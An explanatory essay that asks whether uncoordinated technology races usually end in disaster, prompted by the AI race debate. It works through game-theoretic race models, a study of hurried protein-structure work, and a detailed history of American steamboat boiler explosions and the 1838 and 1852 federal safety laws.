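# How often uncoordinated technology races have ended in disaster

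## What is the claim, and what would count as a test of it?

A technology race is a contest in which two or more parties develop the same technology and each gains by being first or ahead. The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build the hydrogen bomb in the early 1950s, and steamboat owners, aircraft makers and drug companies have raced for customers. This history is newly relevant because governments and companies now describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race. The White House titled its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". People who fear the AI race cite earlier races to argue that disaster follows when rivals develop a powerful technology without agreed limits.

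*The AI Dilemma*, a 2023 talk to heads of institutions by the American non-profit Center for Humane Technology, makes a well-known version of the claim. It argues that a technology that confers power starts a race, and that "if we don't coordinate, the race will end in tragedy." Eric Ross, a doctoral student in history writing for ZNetwork, draws much the same lesson from the atomic bomb. Ross argues that nobody can win the AI race and that running it only brings a shared catastrophe closer.

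Warnings about uncoordinated technology races combine two claims. The strong claim is that such races usually end in disaster. The weak claim is that racing makes a disaster more likely or more severe. Neither implies the other. If racing doubles the risk of disaster from one in a thousand to one in five hundred, the weak claim is true and the strong claim is false. If a technology is so dangerous that a lone, patient developer would also have caused a disaster, races to build it will usually end in disaster even though racing made no difference.

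Scholars who write about AI races mostly defend the weak form. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that striving to be first risks a race to the bottom on safety practices. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) cites a long literature in which competition, together with costs that fall on outsiders, leads to greater risk-taking. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds some behavioural evidence from a game in which people raced to develop a technology and could choose a safe or an unsafe option. Players who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe one. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and risk preference alone did not explain the pattern. Unsafe development offered a way to catch up in that game, so the result is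 evidence of how people respond to such a reward, but not of how often real industries offer it.

The sceptics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both computer scientists, concede in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that races to the bottom on safety are "historically extremely common". They list American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation as examples. But they also think such races are "highly amenable to well-understood regulatory interventions", because firms skimp on safety when others bear the cost and stop when regulation shifts that cost to them.

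The advocate says that a race ends badly *if* nobody coordinates, and the sceptic replies that somebody usually does. They could agree on every historical fact and still disagree about how long it takes people to coordinate and how many die first.

### What counts as a race, and as coordination

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a narrower definition of a race than the one given above. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, and it requires a race to have a clearly defined goal state. Countries compete over national income, but "there is no GDP race", because that competition has no such goal. On that definition the car industry never raced. The broad definition includes it, which seems right for a question about safety, because a carmaker that gains from being ahead has a reason to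 hurry even without a defined goal.

Narayanan and Kapoor build a different condition into their definition of an AI arms race, which is a situation in which competitors deploy increasingly powerful AI "with inadequate oversight and control". Using that definition would bias a test of the claim, because it excludes rivalries that good rules kept safe, and the remaining cases would look worse than rivalry in general.

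People can also act as if they are in a race when racing is not in their interest. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace 2026) compares the AI industry to a room of champions playing chess when all the prizes might be for checkers. The Manhattan Project is a partial historical example. Its scientists hurried to build an atomic bomb before Nazi Germany did, but Ross notes that Germany had already given up its own attempt by the time the project gathered momentum. Hurry is therefore poor evidence of a race, and one also has to ask whether there was a rival and whether being ahead brought any benefit.

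*Coordination* means any arrangement that holds rivals to common limits, such as a law, a treaty, a shared standard or an insurer's conditions. For example, an insurer coordinates the factory owners who want cover if it refuses to insure a steam boiler until an engineer has inspected it, even if the owners never meet. A technology race is *uncoordinated* while no such arrangement effectively binds the rivals on safety, even if there is a statute that nobody enforces.

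A race is seldom uncoordinated from start to finish, and the uncoordinated period often ends when legislatures act after a disaster. When that happens, the uncoordinated race "ended in disaster" almost by definition. It is more useful to know how much harm built up before the rules came, and whether it fell afterwards while the rivals went on competing.

### Does a race need a winner?

Scott Alexander's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023) raises an objection that would exclude most of the historical cases, because it denies that they were races. It responds to the argument that AI development must not slow down because China might then "win". Alexander supposes that AI is a normal transformative technology, on the scale of electricity, cars or computers, and asks who won those races. Edison got rich from electricity, but the balance of power between nations did not change, and every developed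 country has electricity today. Benz and Ford got rich from cars, but Toyota now matters as much as either of their companies. Computing has so many candidates for winner, from Babbage to Gates, that the question hardly makes sense.

Nuclear weapons are Alexander's great exception, because they are binary. When the United States had stealth bombers, its enemies had slightly worse planes, but when it had the atomic bomb, they had only ordinary bombs, because there is no slightly worse atomic bomb that destroys half a city. Alexander expects AI to resemble the stealth bomber, unless a system crosses some threshold and then improves itself so fast that a lead of months becomes permanent. The argument is conditional throughout. A reader commenting on *ai is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, points out that Alexander has since written an essay titled *AI As Profoundly Abnormal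 Technology*.

This account of who ends up with power holds up well for the examples given. It does not show that such contests are safe, and Alexander does not argue that they are. A firm that could recover from losing this year's orders still has enough reason to cut corners to win them.

Boeing's 737 MAX, for example, entered service in 2017, and two of the aircraft later crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. The majority staff of the House Transportation Committee (2020) found that Boeing had been under "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the new A320neo from its European rival Airbus, and that production pressures had jeopardised passenger safety. Neither company stood to win the airliner business for good. American law required the Federal Aviation Administration to certify the aircraft, so the case does not show what an uncoordinated race looks like.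 The staff also faulted the agency.

Research on structural biologists, who compete to be the first to publish the shapes of proteins, offers better evidence because it has a comparison group. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive of these shapes, includes objective quality measures for each one. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the archive to identify teams that had lost such a contest, and found that these teams were 2.6 per cent less likely to publish, a modest penalty. Winners got more attention, but the contests were "not winner-take-all".

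In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein model competition among biologists who study proteins. A scientist who works longer on a project gets better results but runs a greater risk that somebody else publishes first. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so the model predicts that they will be the most hurried and the worst done. Hill and Stein found that pattern in the archive of protein structures. It was weaker among scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first, as one would expect if the cause were competition rather than the difficulty of the promising proteins. They estimate that improving the poor structures has cost between 1.5 and 8.8 billion dollars since 1971. The finding supports a link between rivalry and haste, but not between rivalry and disaster, because nobody died as a result.

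Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, accept something close to Alexander's description. They argue that AI competition has no finish line and that knowledge spreads between companies. For example, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. They still worry that treating the competition as a race rewards speed over caution and gives companies an excuse to neglect safety.

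Alexander's argument does bear on how hard coordination will be. Where a laggard can catch up, a rival that accepts a limit loses some sales or a little time. Where the technology is binary, the rival may lose everything, so one would expect much more resistance. Electricity, cars and computers therefore stay in the record as races without lasting winners, and the bomb as the case with the highest stakes.

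### How bad is a disaster?

People who argue about whether races end in disaster often have different disasters in mind. Three thresholds keep them apart:

- A *local disaster* is a single failure that kills ten or more people. Each 737 MAX crash was one.
- *Mass harm* means deaths or lasting injuries from one technology that add up to 10,000 or more. Road traffic passes that mark every year.
- A *global catastrophe* is an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity, which today would be more than 800 million people. No technology has caused one.

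The cut-offs, such as the one at ten deaths, are conventions, but the choice of level nearly decides the answer. Almost any technology that stores energy or carries passengers has had a local disaster at some time, with or without rivals, so at that level the strong form is true but we learn very little from it. At the level of global catastrophe it is false for every race so far, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because hardly any past technology could have killed on that scale. Nuclear weapons could have, unlike steam boilers and cars, so it matters how often they have led to *near misses*, which are events that could have become a disaster but did not, such as a false alarm of a missile attack that an officer recognises in time.

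The cases really differ on mass harm, but this measure is awkward because harm accumulates. A car crash seldom kills ten people, so a technology can pass the threshold of 10,000 deaths with almost no local disasters. The two 737 MAX crashes, which shocked the world, killed about a thirtieth of that number. Anything that enough people use for long enough will eventually reach 10,000 deaths, however careful its makers are, so the total alone doesn't show whether an industry was reckless or its product was just widely used.

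### Two comparisons

The obvious way to test the strong form is to compute a *base rate*, the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred. If three of twelve past races had led to mass harm, the base rate of mass harm would be 25 per cent. The figure depends on the *reference class*, the set of past cases chosen as comparable, such as all weapons programmes since 1900 or all new means of transport. The choice is especially disputable for AI. Rendall and colleagues name three dangers of an AI race: being overtaken by a rival, stumbling into war, and losing control to agents far more intelligent than people. The first two are familiar from earlier arms races, but the third is new, and no reference class contains a case of it.

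Even a well-chosen base rate needs two comparisons behind it before it says anything about racing.

One measure is harm per unit of use, or the *exposure-adjusted rate*. If a means of transport kills 1,000 people in a year when passengers travel a billion miles, and 2,000 people some years later when they travel ten billion, deaths have doubled but deaths per million person-miles have fallen from 1 to 0.2. Both figures are accurate, so a campaigner will quote the first and an industry lobbyist the second. The choice of unit also affects the result, since aircraft look safer per mile than per flight. The measure doesn't work for nuclear weapons, because using them *is* the harm, so the natural unit becomes years in which the weapons were ready for use.

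The other comparison is between harm with the race and harm without it. *Attributable harm* is the part of the harm that would not have happened without the race, or with coordination. Deaths from a boiler explosion are attributable to the race if the captain overloaded the boiler to beat a rival boat, but not if it burst because of a flaw in the iron that no engineer of the day could have detected. The amount of attributable harm can also depend on whether the comparison is with no race or with coordination. A monopolist who doesn't have to compensate accident victims also has a motive to skimp on safety, so removing the rivals might save nobody even if an inspection law would save thousands.

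A little algebra shows what is at stake. Harm is use, $U$, multiplied by harm per use, $r$. Write $U_1$ and $r_1$ for the world with the race, and $U_0$ and $r_0$ for the world without it. Attributable harm is then

$$U_1 r_1 - U_0 r_0 = (r_1 - r_0)\,U_0 + (U_1 - U_0)\,r_1.$$

If racing raises use from 100 to 150 million trips and deaths from 2 to 3 per million trips, total deaths rise from 200 to 450, and the race accounts for the extra 250. Of these, 100 come from the original 100 million trips becoming more dangerous, which is what people mean by cutting corners. The other 150 come from the 50 million added trips, and the people who took those trips presumably benefited from them.

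The difference $r_1 - r_0$ can also be negative, when rivals compete on safety. Narayanan and Kapoor think this happened with self-driving cars. Waymo deployed cautiously and leads on safety. Cruise deployed more aggressively, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. They are probably right that safety was a commercial advantage in that market, but regulators could revoke licences throughout, so this is an example of competition under coordination.

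Nobody can rerun history without the rivals, so historians and economists compare the same technology before and after a rule, in countries with and without one, or among people with more and less to gain from being first, as with the biologists. Each comparison can mislead. For example, engineering usually improves over the same years in which the rules arrive, so the benefits of better steel can look like effects of the law in a before-and-after comparison.

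### Six technologies

Steam boilers, radio, aviation, automobiles, medicines and nuclear weapons make a workable set of cases because people competed hard over each of them and each has a record long enough to examine. The rivals were firms seeking customers in some cases, states seeking security in others, and both in aviation. Most of the six eventually acquired effective rules, which allows a comparison of before and after. Radio is included because rivals there could do damage without any machine exploding or crashing. The disputants also use several of these examples. Alexander cites cars and the bomb, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite steamboats and aviation.

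The six technologies are not a random sample, since no list exists of all the technologies over which people have competed. Historians of safety write about boilers because boilers killed people. Makers of sewing machines and typewriters competed too, but their rivalries caused few deaths and led to few inquiries. This biases the set towards harm. There is a smaller bias the other way, because all six technologies survived, and one that its makers abandoned after early disasters would be missing. If four of the six races turned out badly, it would not follow that two-thirds of all races do.

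## Why would racing make a technology more dangerous?

Precautions usually take money, time or both. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a mathematical model of AI races, a developer who follows safety procedures pays for them and also works more slowly than one who doesn't. A developer without rivals who launches a month late loses only a month's revenue, but if whoever finishes first takes most of the reward, the same delay can mean losing nearly all of it.

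A developer bears only part of the harm when its technology fails, because passengers, neighbours and patients bear the rest, so it weighs the full cost of a precaution against only part of the benefit. Its rivals make the same calculation, and they may all drop the same precaution. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this a collective action problem, in which all the companies invest less in safety than they would prefer but keep roughly the same positions in the race.

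Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the race to AGI does not have this structure, because racing also raises the risks to the racer. Whether those risks would deter anyone depends on their size and the size of the prize, so a numerical model is useful.

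### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple one. They designed it for AI but think it fits other races in which reaching the goal first brings a large advantage. It has four quantities:

- $n$ is the number of teams.
- $c$ is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and $\mu$.
- $s$ is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
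- $e$ is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Each team's score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project then succeeds with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at $1 - e$ and a disaster at 0. When $\mu$ is large, capability mostly decides the race, because dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score.

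Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning instead of losing is worth $es$ to it. Against that, it adds $\varepsilon$ to the risk of disaster in the one case in $n$ where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when $s = \mu/(en)$, so

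$$P(\text{disaster}) = 1 - \frac{\mu}{en} \quad \text{if } \mu < en, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

If two bitter rivals, with $\mu = 1$ and $e = 1$, both take full precautions, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. If one cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5 per cent and its payoff to about 0.54, while the careful team's payoff falls to about 0.41. The careful team then has reason to cut its safety too. Both teams stop cutting at $s = 0.5$, because a further cut to 0.4 would lower a team's payoff from 0.25 to 0.24. The chance of disaster is then 50 per cent, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would have been if both had taken full precautions.

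The model gives different risks when the teams know more. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to four races.

| Teams | Enmity $e$ | Weight of capability $\mu$ | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
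| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a newer model, by Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors, in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. In the older model, however, adding teams can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability counts for a lot. With $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 5$, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team seldom beats four others.

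Less hostility between teams never increases the danger and may reduce it. Knowing more about their own and their rivals' capabilities usually increases the danger, because a team that learns it is weak has reason to take more risks, and so does a leader who learns that a rival is close behind.

The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not estimates for any real technology. In the model, a team with no rivals would take full precautions, so all the harm comes from racing, whereas real monopolists also skimp on precautions. On the other hand, the model's winner bears all the harm from any disaster it causes, and a firm that could leave part of that harm to others would presumably take even fewer precautions.

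The rule that the top score always wins is also too strict, since luck plays a part in research. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let the lower score sometimes win and varied how much a small lead counts. In their model, races were usually more dangerous when small leads were decisive. Except in races where small leads were very decisive, letting rivals see each other's capabilities was safer than secrecy, because states often discovered that they were far apart and stopped competing so hard.

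Their historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published their results on fission. American scientists started concealing theirs as success began to seem likely. This example fits the model loosely at best, because secrecy isn't the same as carelessness.

These are one-off contests, whereas many real rivals watch each other for years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment while knowledge of safety advances at a fixed pace. Even without an outside authority, the firms can reach an equilibrium in which both hold back. This is more likely when the danger is greater, safety knowledge advances faster or the firms are more patient. Restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden, presumably because neither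 firm can tell whether the other has slowed down.

### Why safer engineering may not make a race safer

Making the technology itself safer may not solve the problem. In a model by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and three co-authors, safety breakthroughs do not always lead to safer AI systems (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022, *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*).

Suppose a product with a given level of performance carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster, and a discovery halves that risk. A firm could keep the same performance and accept the lower risk, or it could raise performance until the risk was close to 10 per cent again. A firm that fears its rivals will raise performance has good reason to do the same. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that competition can completely cancel the discovery's safety benefit.

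This is an example of risk compensation, the tendency to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. With seat belts and bicycle helmets, it usually reduces the benefit without eliminating it. In the model, a safety discovery can *raise* the total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers that highly unlikely in practice.

The offset does not occur in firms that already run their technology at the highest performance they can afford. They cannot trade extra safety for more performance, so a safety improvement always reduces risk. Small improvements therefore do the most good among the most reckless firms, because moderately careful firms can still respond by speeding up.

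In the historical cases, better steel or brakes therefore need not have reduced deaths per trip, because some of the improvement may have been used to run at higher pressures and speeds.

### How biologists behave when they fear a rival

Hill and Stein's study of protein structures is the best direct measurement of the mechanism. It found that the most promising proteins attract the most hurried work. Hill and Stein examined 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. They estimated how attractive each protein looked before anyone had solved it by predicting its later citations from facts known in advance, such as its type, its species and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

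Teams raced each other on about 6 per cent of the unattractive proteins, and the share was nearly 4 percentage points higher for the attractive ones. Teams finished the attractive structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Allowing for the size and complexity of the proteins reduced the difference in quality by only a tenth. The pattern was weaker among scientists in publicly funded groups, who had less reason to care about publishing first. Their task was to fill gaps in the map of known proteins, and they published papers on only about a fifth of their structures. The pattern was stronger among the other scientists by about four months of working time and 0.4 standard deviations of quality, which Hill and Stein attribute to competition. If they are right, competition accounts for somewhat more than half of the original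 gap in quality.

They also ran a survey experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined a project of their own. Participants expected to finish in 11 months if told that a rival team was very likely, and in 17 months if told that one was unlikely. The score for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4 per cent lower when a rival was very likely. Researchers in other sciences mostly gave similar answers. Only about a tenth of the structural biologists contacted replied, and scientists may not like to admit that they would skip a check, so the true effect on care could be larger.

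In a simple comparison, however, structures that really were the subject of a race were hardly worse than the others. Hill and Stein reply that the fear of a rival matters more than whether there is one, since scientists who work in secret often don't know. This is plausible, but it means that the finding rests on comparing kinds of protein and kinds of laboratory, not races with non-races. Their measure of working time also leaves out growing the crystals, which can be the slowest step.

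Later teams recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality, though the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein don't conclude that science needs less competition, since rivalry may also make people work harder.

In the early days of structural biology, once a team had grown crystals of a protein, rivals usually left that protein alone, so the team could take its time. This informal coordination broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarce.

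### What pushes the other way

A firm that cuts corners may lose customers, face lawsuits or wreck its own property. Suppose that skipping a precaution saves the firm $k$ in direct costs and wins it orders worth $b$ from rivals. Skipping also adds a probability $q$ of an accident that does total harm $D$, of which the firm bears a share $\lambda$. A firm that cares only about profit skips the precaution if

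$$k + b > \lambda q D.$$

Society as a whole neither gains nor loses much when orders move from one firm to another, so from its standpoint skipping makes sense only if $k > qD$.

Suppose a precaution costs 1 million dollars, and the delay would hand 4 million dollars of business to a rival if there is one. Skipping the precaution adds a 1 per cent chance of an accident that does a billion dollars of harm, an expected loss of 10 million, so the precaution is worth taking. A monopolist will take it if it bears more than 10 per cent of the harm, but a racing firm will do so only if it bears more than 50 per cent. Racing therefore adds danger only when the firm bears between 10 and 50 per cent of the harm, because both would skip the precaution below that range and take it above.

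*Liability*, the legal duty to compensate victims, raises $\lambda$. It works when victims can prove who hurt them and the firm can pay. A firm with assets of 300 million dollars can't pay for more than 30 per cent of a billion-dollar disaster, and in this example a 30 per cent share would restrain the monopolist but not the racer. Compulsory insurance can make up the difference if the insurer inspects before it sells cover, as boiler insurers did. Liability is also weak against harms that take decades to appear, because the firm may no longer exist by then.

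Reputation discourages carelessness only if careless teams are likely to be found out. In the model in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), teams share a market in proportion to their speed, and an unsafe team that is exposed gets nothing. If carelessness makes a team twice as fast as a careful rival, its share rises from a half to two-thirds. Cutting corners is then profitable unless the chance of exposure exceeds one in four, even before counting the money saved on safety. Reputation should therefore work best where accidents are frequent, visible and easy to trace to one maker, and work badly against rare disasters, since a careless firm can go for years with a clean record.

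*Customers who pay for safety* can do more, because they can make $b$ negative, so that a careless firm loses orders instead of winning them. This happens only if the buyers are the people at risk and can tell a safe product from a dangerous one before they buy. A passenger may choose a safer airline, but someone who lives beside a factory can't choose a safer boiler for it.

The outcome can change abruptly with the strength of these pressures. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* analyses a simple case of its own game, in which each of two companies is either always safe or always unsafe and an unsafe one may lose everything. Both companies end up unsafe if the chance of that loss is below 51.5 per cent, and both end up safe if it is above 92.1 per cent. With the same payoffs, both would be better off if both were safe once the chance exceeded about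 13 per cent, so over a wide range each company's best choice leaves both worse off.

Between 51.5 and 92.1 per cent, either outcome is stable, and each company will be careful if it expects the other to be. A published standard or a credible promise might be enough in that range. Below it, somebody has to change the payoffs, for example with a fine or an inspection.

Governments that race for weapons escape most of these pressures. They have no customers to lose, courts can seldom make them compensate foreigners, and secrecy hides their mistakes. They still have their own fear of a disaster, but that may not be enough. In the two-team example from Armstrong and colleagues, both teams stood to lose everything in a disaster, yet accepted a 50% chance of one because losing to the rival was just as bad.

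## Did competition make steam boilers explode?

A steam boiler is a closed iron vessel in which a fire turns water into steam, and the steam's pressure drives an engine. A typical boiler on a Mississippi steamboat in the late 1830s was a horizontal cylinder 32 feet long with a fire at one end. Two wide tubes called flues carried hot gas through the water inside it. A large boat carried up to seven of these boilers side by side, close to the passengers.

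Most engineers of the time thought low water was the main danger. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) explains that only about an inch of water covered the flues. If the water fell below them, the bare iron grew red-hot and weak, and the steam could crush the flue. The boiler plates were also thin, a quarter of an inch or less. Some makers sold poor iron under a false quality stamp, and cracks could start at the rivet holes. Even a sound boiler would burst if the pressure rose high enough, and crews often disabled the safety valve that should have let the steam out. Bernhardt equates the explosive energy of a typical western boiler with that of about 300 pounds of dynamite.

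### After Watt's patent

Until 1800 a patent protected the British engine builders James Watt and Matthew Boulton from competition. They used steam at only 5 to 15 pounds per square inch. Higher pressure would have made their engines more powerful and cheaper to run, but Watt thought the risk of explosion unacceptable. The partners petitioned Parliament to ban high-pressure engines, according to the encyclopedia article *Safety Engineering*.

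Soon after the patent expired, Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States introduced such engines anyway. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist, notes in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021) that Boulton and Watt could not have stopped this by refusing to take part, because many other engineers, most of them poorly trained, were willing to take the risk. Steamboats on the western rivers of the United States started with boiler pressures of 50 to 125 psi and passed 200 psi by the mid-1850s.

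The evidence is mixed on whether the end of Watt's cautious monopoly started a race to the bottom. Watt's caution was also good for business, and Trevithick complained that Boulton and Watt spread exaggerated reports of an explosion to hurt a competitor. High pressure also had advantages. Western boats needed light, powerful engines to climb fast, shallow rivers, and a boat without enough power could hit rocks or another boat. Bernhardt writes that many more passengers drowned in such collisions than died in explosions. It isn't clear that low pressure was safer in practice. Before 1832, low-pressure boiler explosions, mostly in the East, had injured more people than high-pressure ones, but nobody has adjusted those figures for miles travelled.

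American steamboats also began under a monopoly, with Robert Fulton and Robert Livingston's company holding exclusive rights in New York and Louisiana. A federal judge in New Orleans threw out the company's suit against a rival, and the Supreme Court ended the New York monopoly in 1824 (White 2019, *Blood and Steam*). The rivers were then open to anyone with a boat, and any man who claimed to understand boilers could get work on a steamboat.

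### More deaths, but safer travel

The historian Louis Hunter estimated that steamboat explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. The Commissioner of Patents counted fewer, 2,562 deaths in 233 explosions over the same years, and the economist David Denault later estimated 2,221. About four-fifths of the deaths occurred on the western rivers, chiefly the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries.

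In an influential 1966 article, another historian, John Burke, presented this as a failure of self-regulation. Politicians had trusted owners' enlightened self-interest to protect the public. Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped defeat a safety bill, said that nearly all steamboat owners were men of the highest integrity. He also said that he had never been in an accident, because he always asked whether the machinery was in good order before he boarded. In Burke's account, explosions and the efforts of scientists slowly discredited this trust in owners until Congress acted.

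Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, accept that many people died but dispute that self-regulation was failing. They combined a corrected list of explosions on the western rivers with new estimates of how far passengers and crews travelled. By their figures, explosions killed 0.60 people per million person-miles in 1825, 0.47 in 1838, 0.16 in 1850 and 0.12 in 1852. The worst year was 1830, at 1.15, but this peak may be exaggerated because the traffic figure for 1830 is the same as for 1828, when the fleet was much smaller.

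The yearly figures vary widely because one bad explosion could double a year's toll, so the table groups them and converts them back into deaths.

| Years | Person-miles (millions) | Deaths from explosions | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–1830 | 551 | about 200 | 0.37 |
| 1831–1838 | 2,991 | 735 | 0.25 |
| 1839–1852 | 16,871 | 1,557 | 0.09 |
| 1853–1860 | 20,752 | 578 | 0.03 |

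Between 1825 and 1852, annual deaths from steamboat boiler explosions rose from 30 to 238, but travel grew fortyfold, so the risk per mile fell by four-fifths. Newspaper readers saw more and worse disasters over the same period. Langlois and colleagues point out that boiler deaths per mile were of the same order of magnitude as deaths per mile on American roads for most of the twentieth century. Their figures leave out fires and collisions with sunken trees, so the total risk of steamboat travel was higher.

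The falling rate also bears on risk compensation. Owners did raise pressures as boilers improved, but not by enough to cancel the improvement.

### What the two federal laws achieved

States were the first to try regulation, beginning with Alabama in the 1820s. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective because each applied only to travel within one state.

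Congress passed its first steamboat safety law in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. The law required inspections every six months but set no criteria for them. Owners paid the inspector five dollars a visit, his only pay for the work, so many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages, the usual problem with relying on liability.

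The law of 1852 was much stricter. It created a federal inspection service and required a yearly hydrostatic test, in which inspectors filled the boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure. Inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots. Each boat needed a safety valve locked against tampering by the crew, an adequate water supply for the boilers, and iron stamped according to quality. Enforcement was imperfect. Bernhardt gives the legal limit on pressure as 150 psi but adds that inspectors were often satisfied if they could hold boats to 170. Langlois and colleagues give the limit as 110.

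To separate the effect of the laws from the general improvement, Langlois and colleagues ran a statistical regression that held constant the passage of time, the age of the fleet and the crowding of the boats. The 1838 law had no significant effect. After the 1852 law, the explosion rate was about 65 per cent lower than expected from the other factors, and the death rate about 83 per cent lower. Given the standard error, the drop in explosions could plausibly be anywhere from a third to four-fifths.

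They also used the trend before the law to project what would have happened without it. The table gives explosions per billion person-miles.

| Year | Actual | Projected without the law | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 2.18 | 9.50 | 77% |
| 1854 | 4.76 | 8.12 | 41% |
| 1855 | 2.89 | 7.50 | 61% |
| 1856 | 1.27 | 6.36 | 80% |
| 1857 | 1.42 | 5.73 | 75% |
| 1858 | 1.80 | 5.58 | 68% |
| 1859 | 2.56 | 4.90 | 48% |
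| 1860 | 2.16 | 3.73 | 42% |

Multiplied by the distance travelled each year, these rates give 47 or 48 explosions over the eight years instead of about 131, a reduction of nearly two-thirds. Almost all of the reduction came at once, since the actual rate was about the same in 1860 as in 1853, while the projected rate kept falling. If the projection is right, the improvement would have come without the law, but some years later. The projection may be too optimistic, because the early rate of progress might not have continued.

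The regression cannot show that the law caused the whole drop. Several improvements spread shortly before 1852, including clearer water gauges, stronger boiler ends and a better water pump. In 1849 the government also printed 10,000 copies of a report on the causes of explosions. Langlois and colleagues checked the timing by testing for a drop as if the law had passed in other years. They found no significant drop for 1848 or 1850, which supports the law as the cause. However, new equipment that most owners adopted at about the same time could produce a similar pattern, and the study had no comparable rivers without the law as a control.

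An engineer who had lobbied for the law was less cautious. In an August 1853 letter in Scientific American, *The New Steamboat Law*, he said he believed that no passenger had died on the Mississippi and its tributaries since the law took effect in January, compared with more than 500 people in the same months of 1852. Langlois and colleagues' figures also imply that explosions killed only ten people in all of 1853. But 1852 had been unusually bad, so comparing only those two years exaggerates the law's effect.

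The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw thinks the inspectors "almost certainly" saved lives. A reviewer in the Claremont Review of Books doubts it and credits such progress mostly to technology and to owners' interest in keeping their customers alive. The data up to 1852 support the reviewer, because the rate fell steadily over those years without effective rules. But a gradual trend does not explain why explosions dropped so far below it in the first year of inspections.

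More people therefore probably died because effective rules were delayed. If inspections like those of 1852 had begun in 1839 and had cut deaths by the same two-thirds, about 1,000 of the 1,557 people who died in explosions from 1839 to 1852 would have lived. That estimate is probably too high, since some of the equipment was not yet available, although the hydrostatic test was. It covers the harm that coordination could have prevented, but does not show how much of that harm came from competition, because the regression does not measure how hard the boats competed.

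### Races between boats

Contemporaries had a simpler theory, that captains blew up their boats by racing. Crews did sometimes tie down safety valves and feed the fires with resin, turpentine or lard. Bernhardt quotes an 1830 account of a captain who jumped on the safety valve when another boat overtook him and swore to "beat her, or else blow up". The *Moselle* was reputed to be the fastest boat on the river, and White writes that her captain wanted to defend that reputation after another boat nearly matched her speed. All four of her boilers exploded as she left Cincinnati in April 1838, killing at least 81 people.

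Contemporaries attributed only 41 of the 1,319 known steamboat boiler explosions in the United States, about 3 per cent, to a race. Those 41 explosions killed between 967 and 1,309 people.

Racing cases made up a larger share of deaths than of explosions. The thirteen cases up to 1848 killed between 362 and 584 people. That is equal to about 6 per cent of the explosions and 14 to 23 per cent of the deaths in the Commissioner of Patents' count for the same period. The boats that raced were mostly fast passenger vessels, so their explosions killed more people. Newspapers may also have been more likely to report a race when many people had died.

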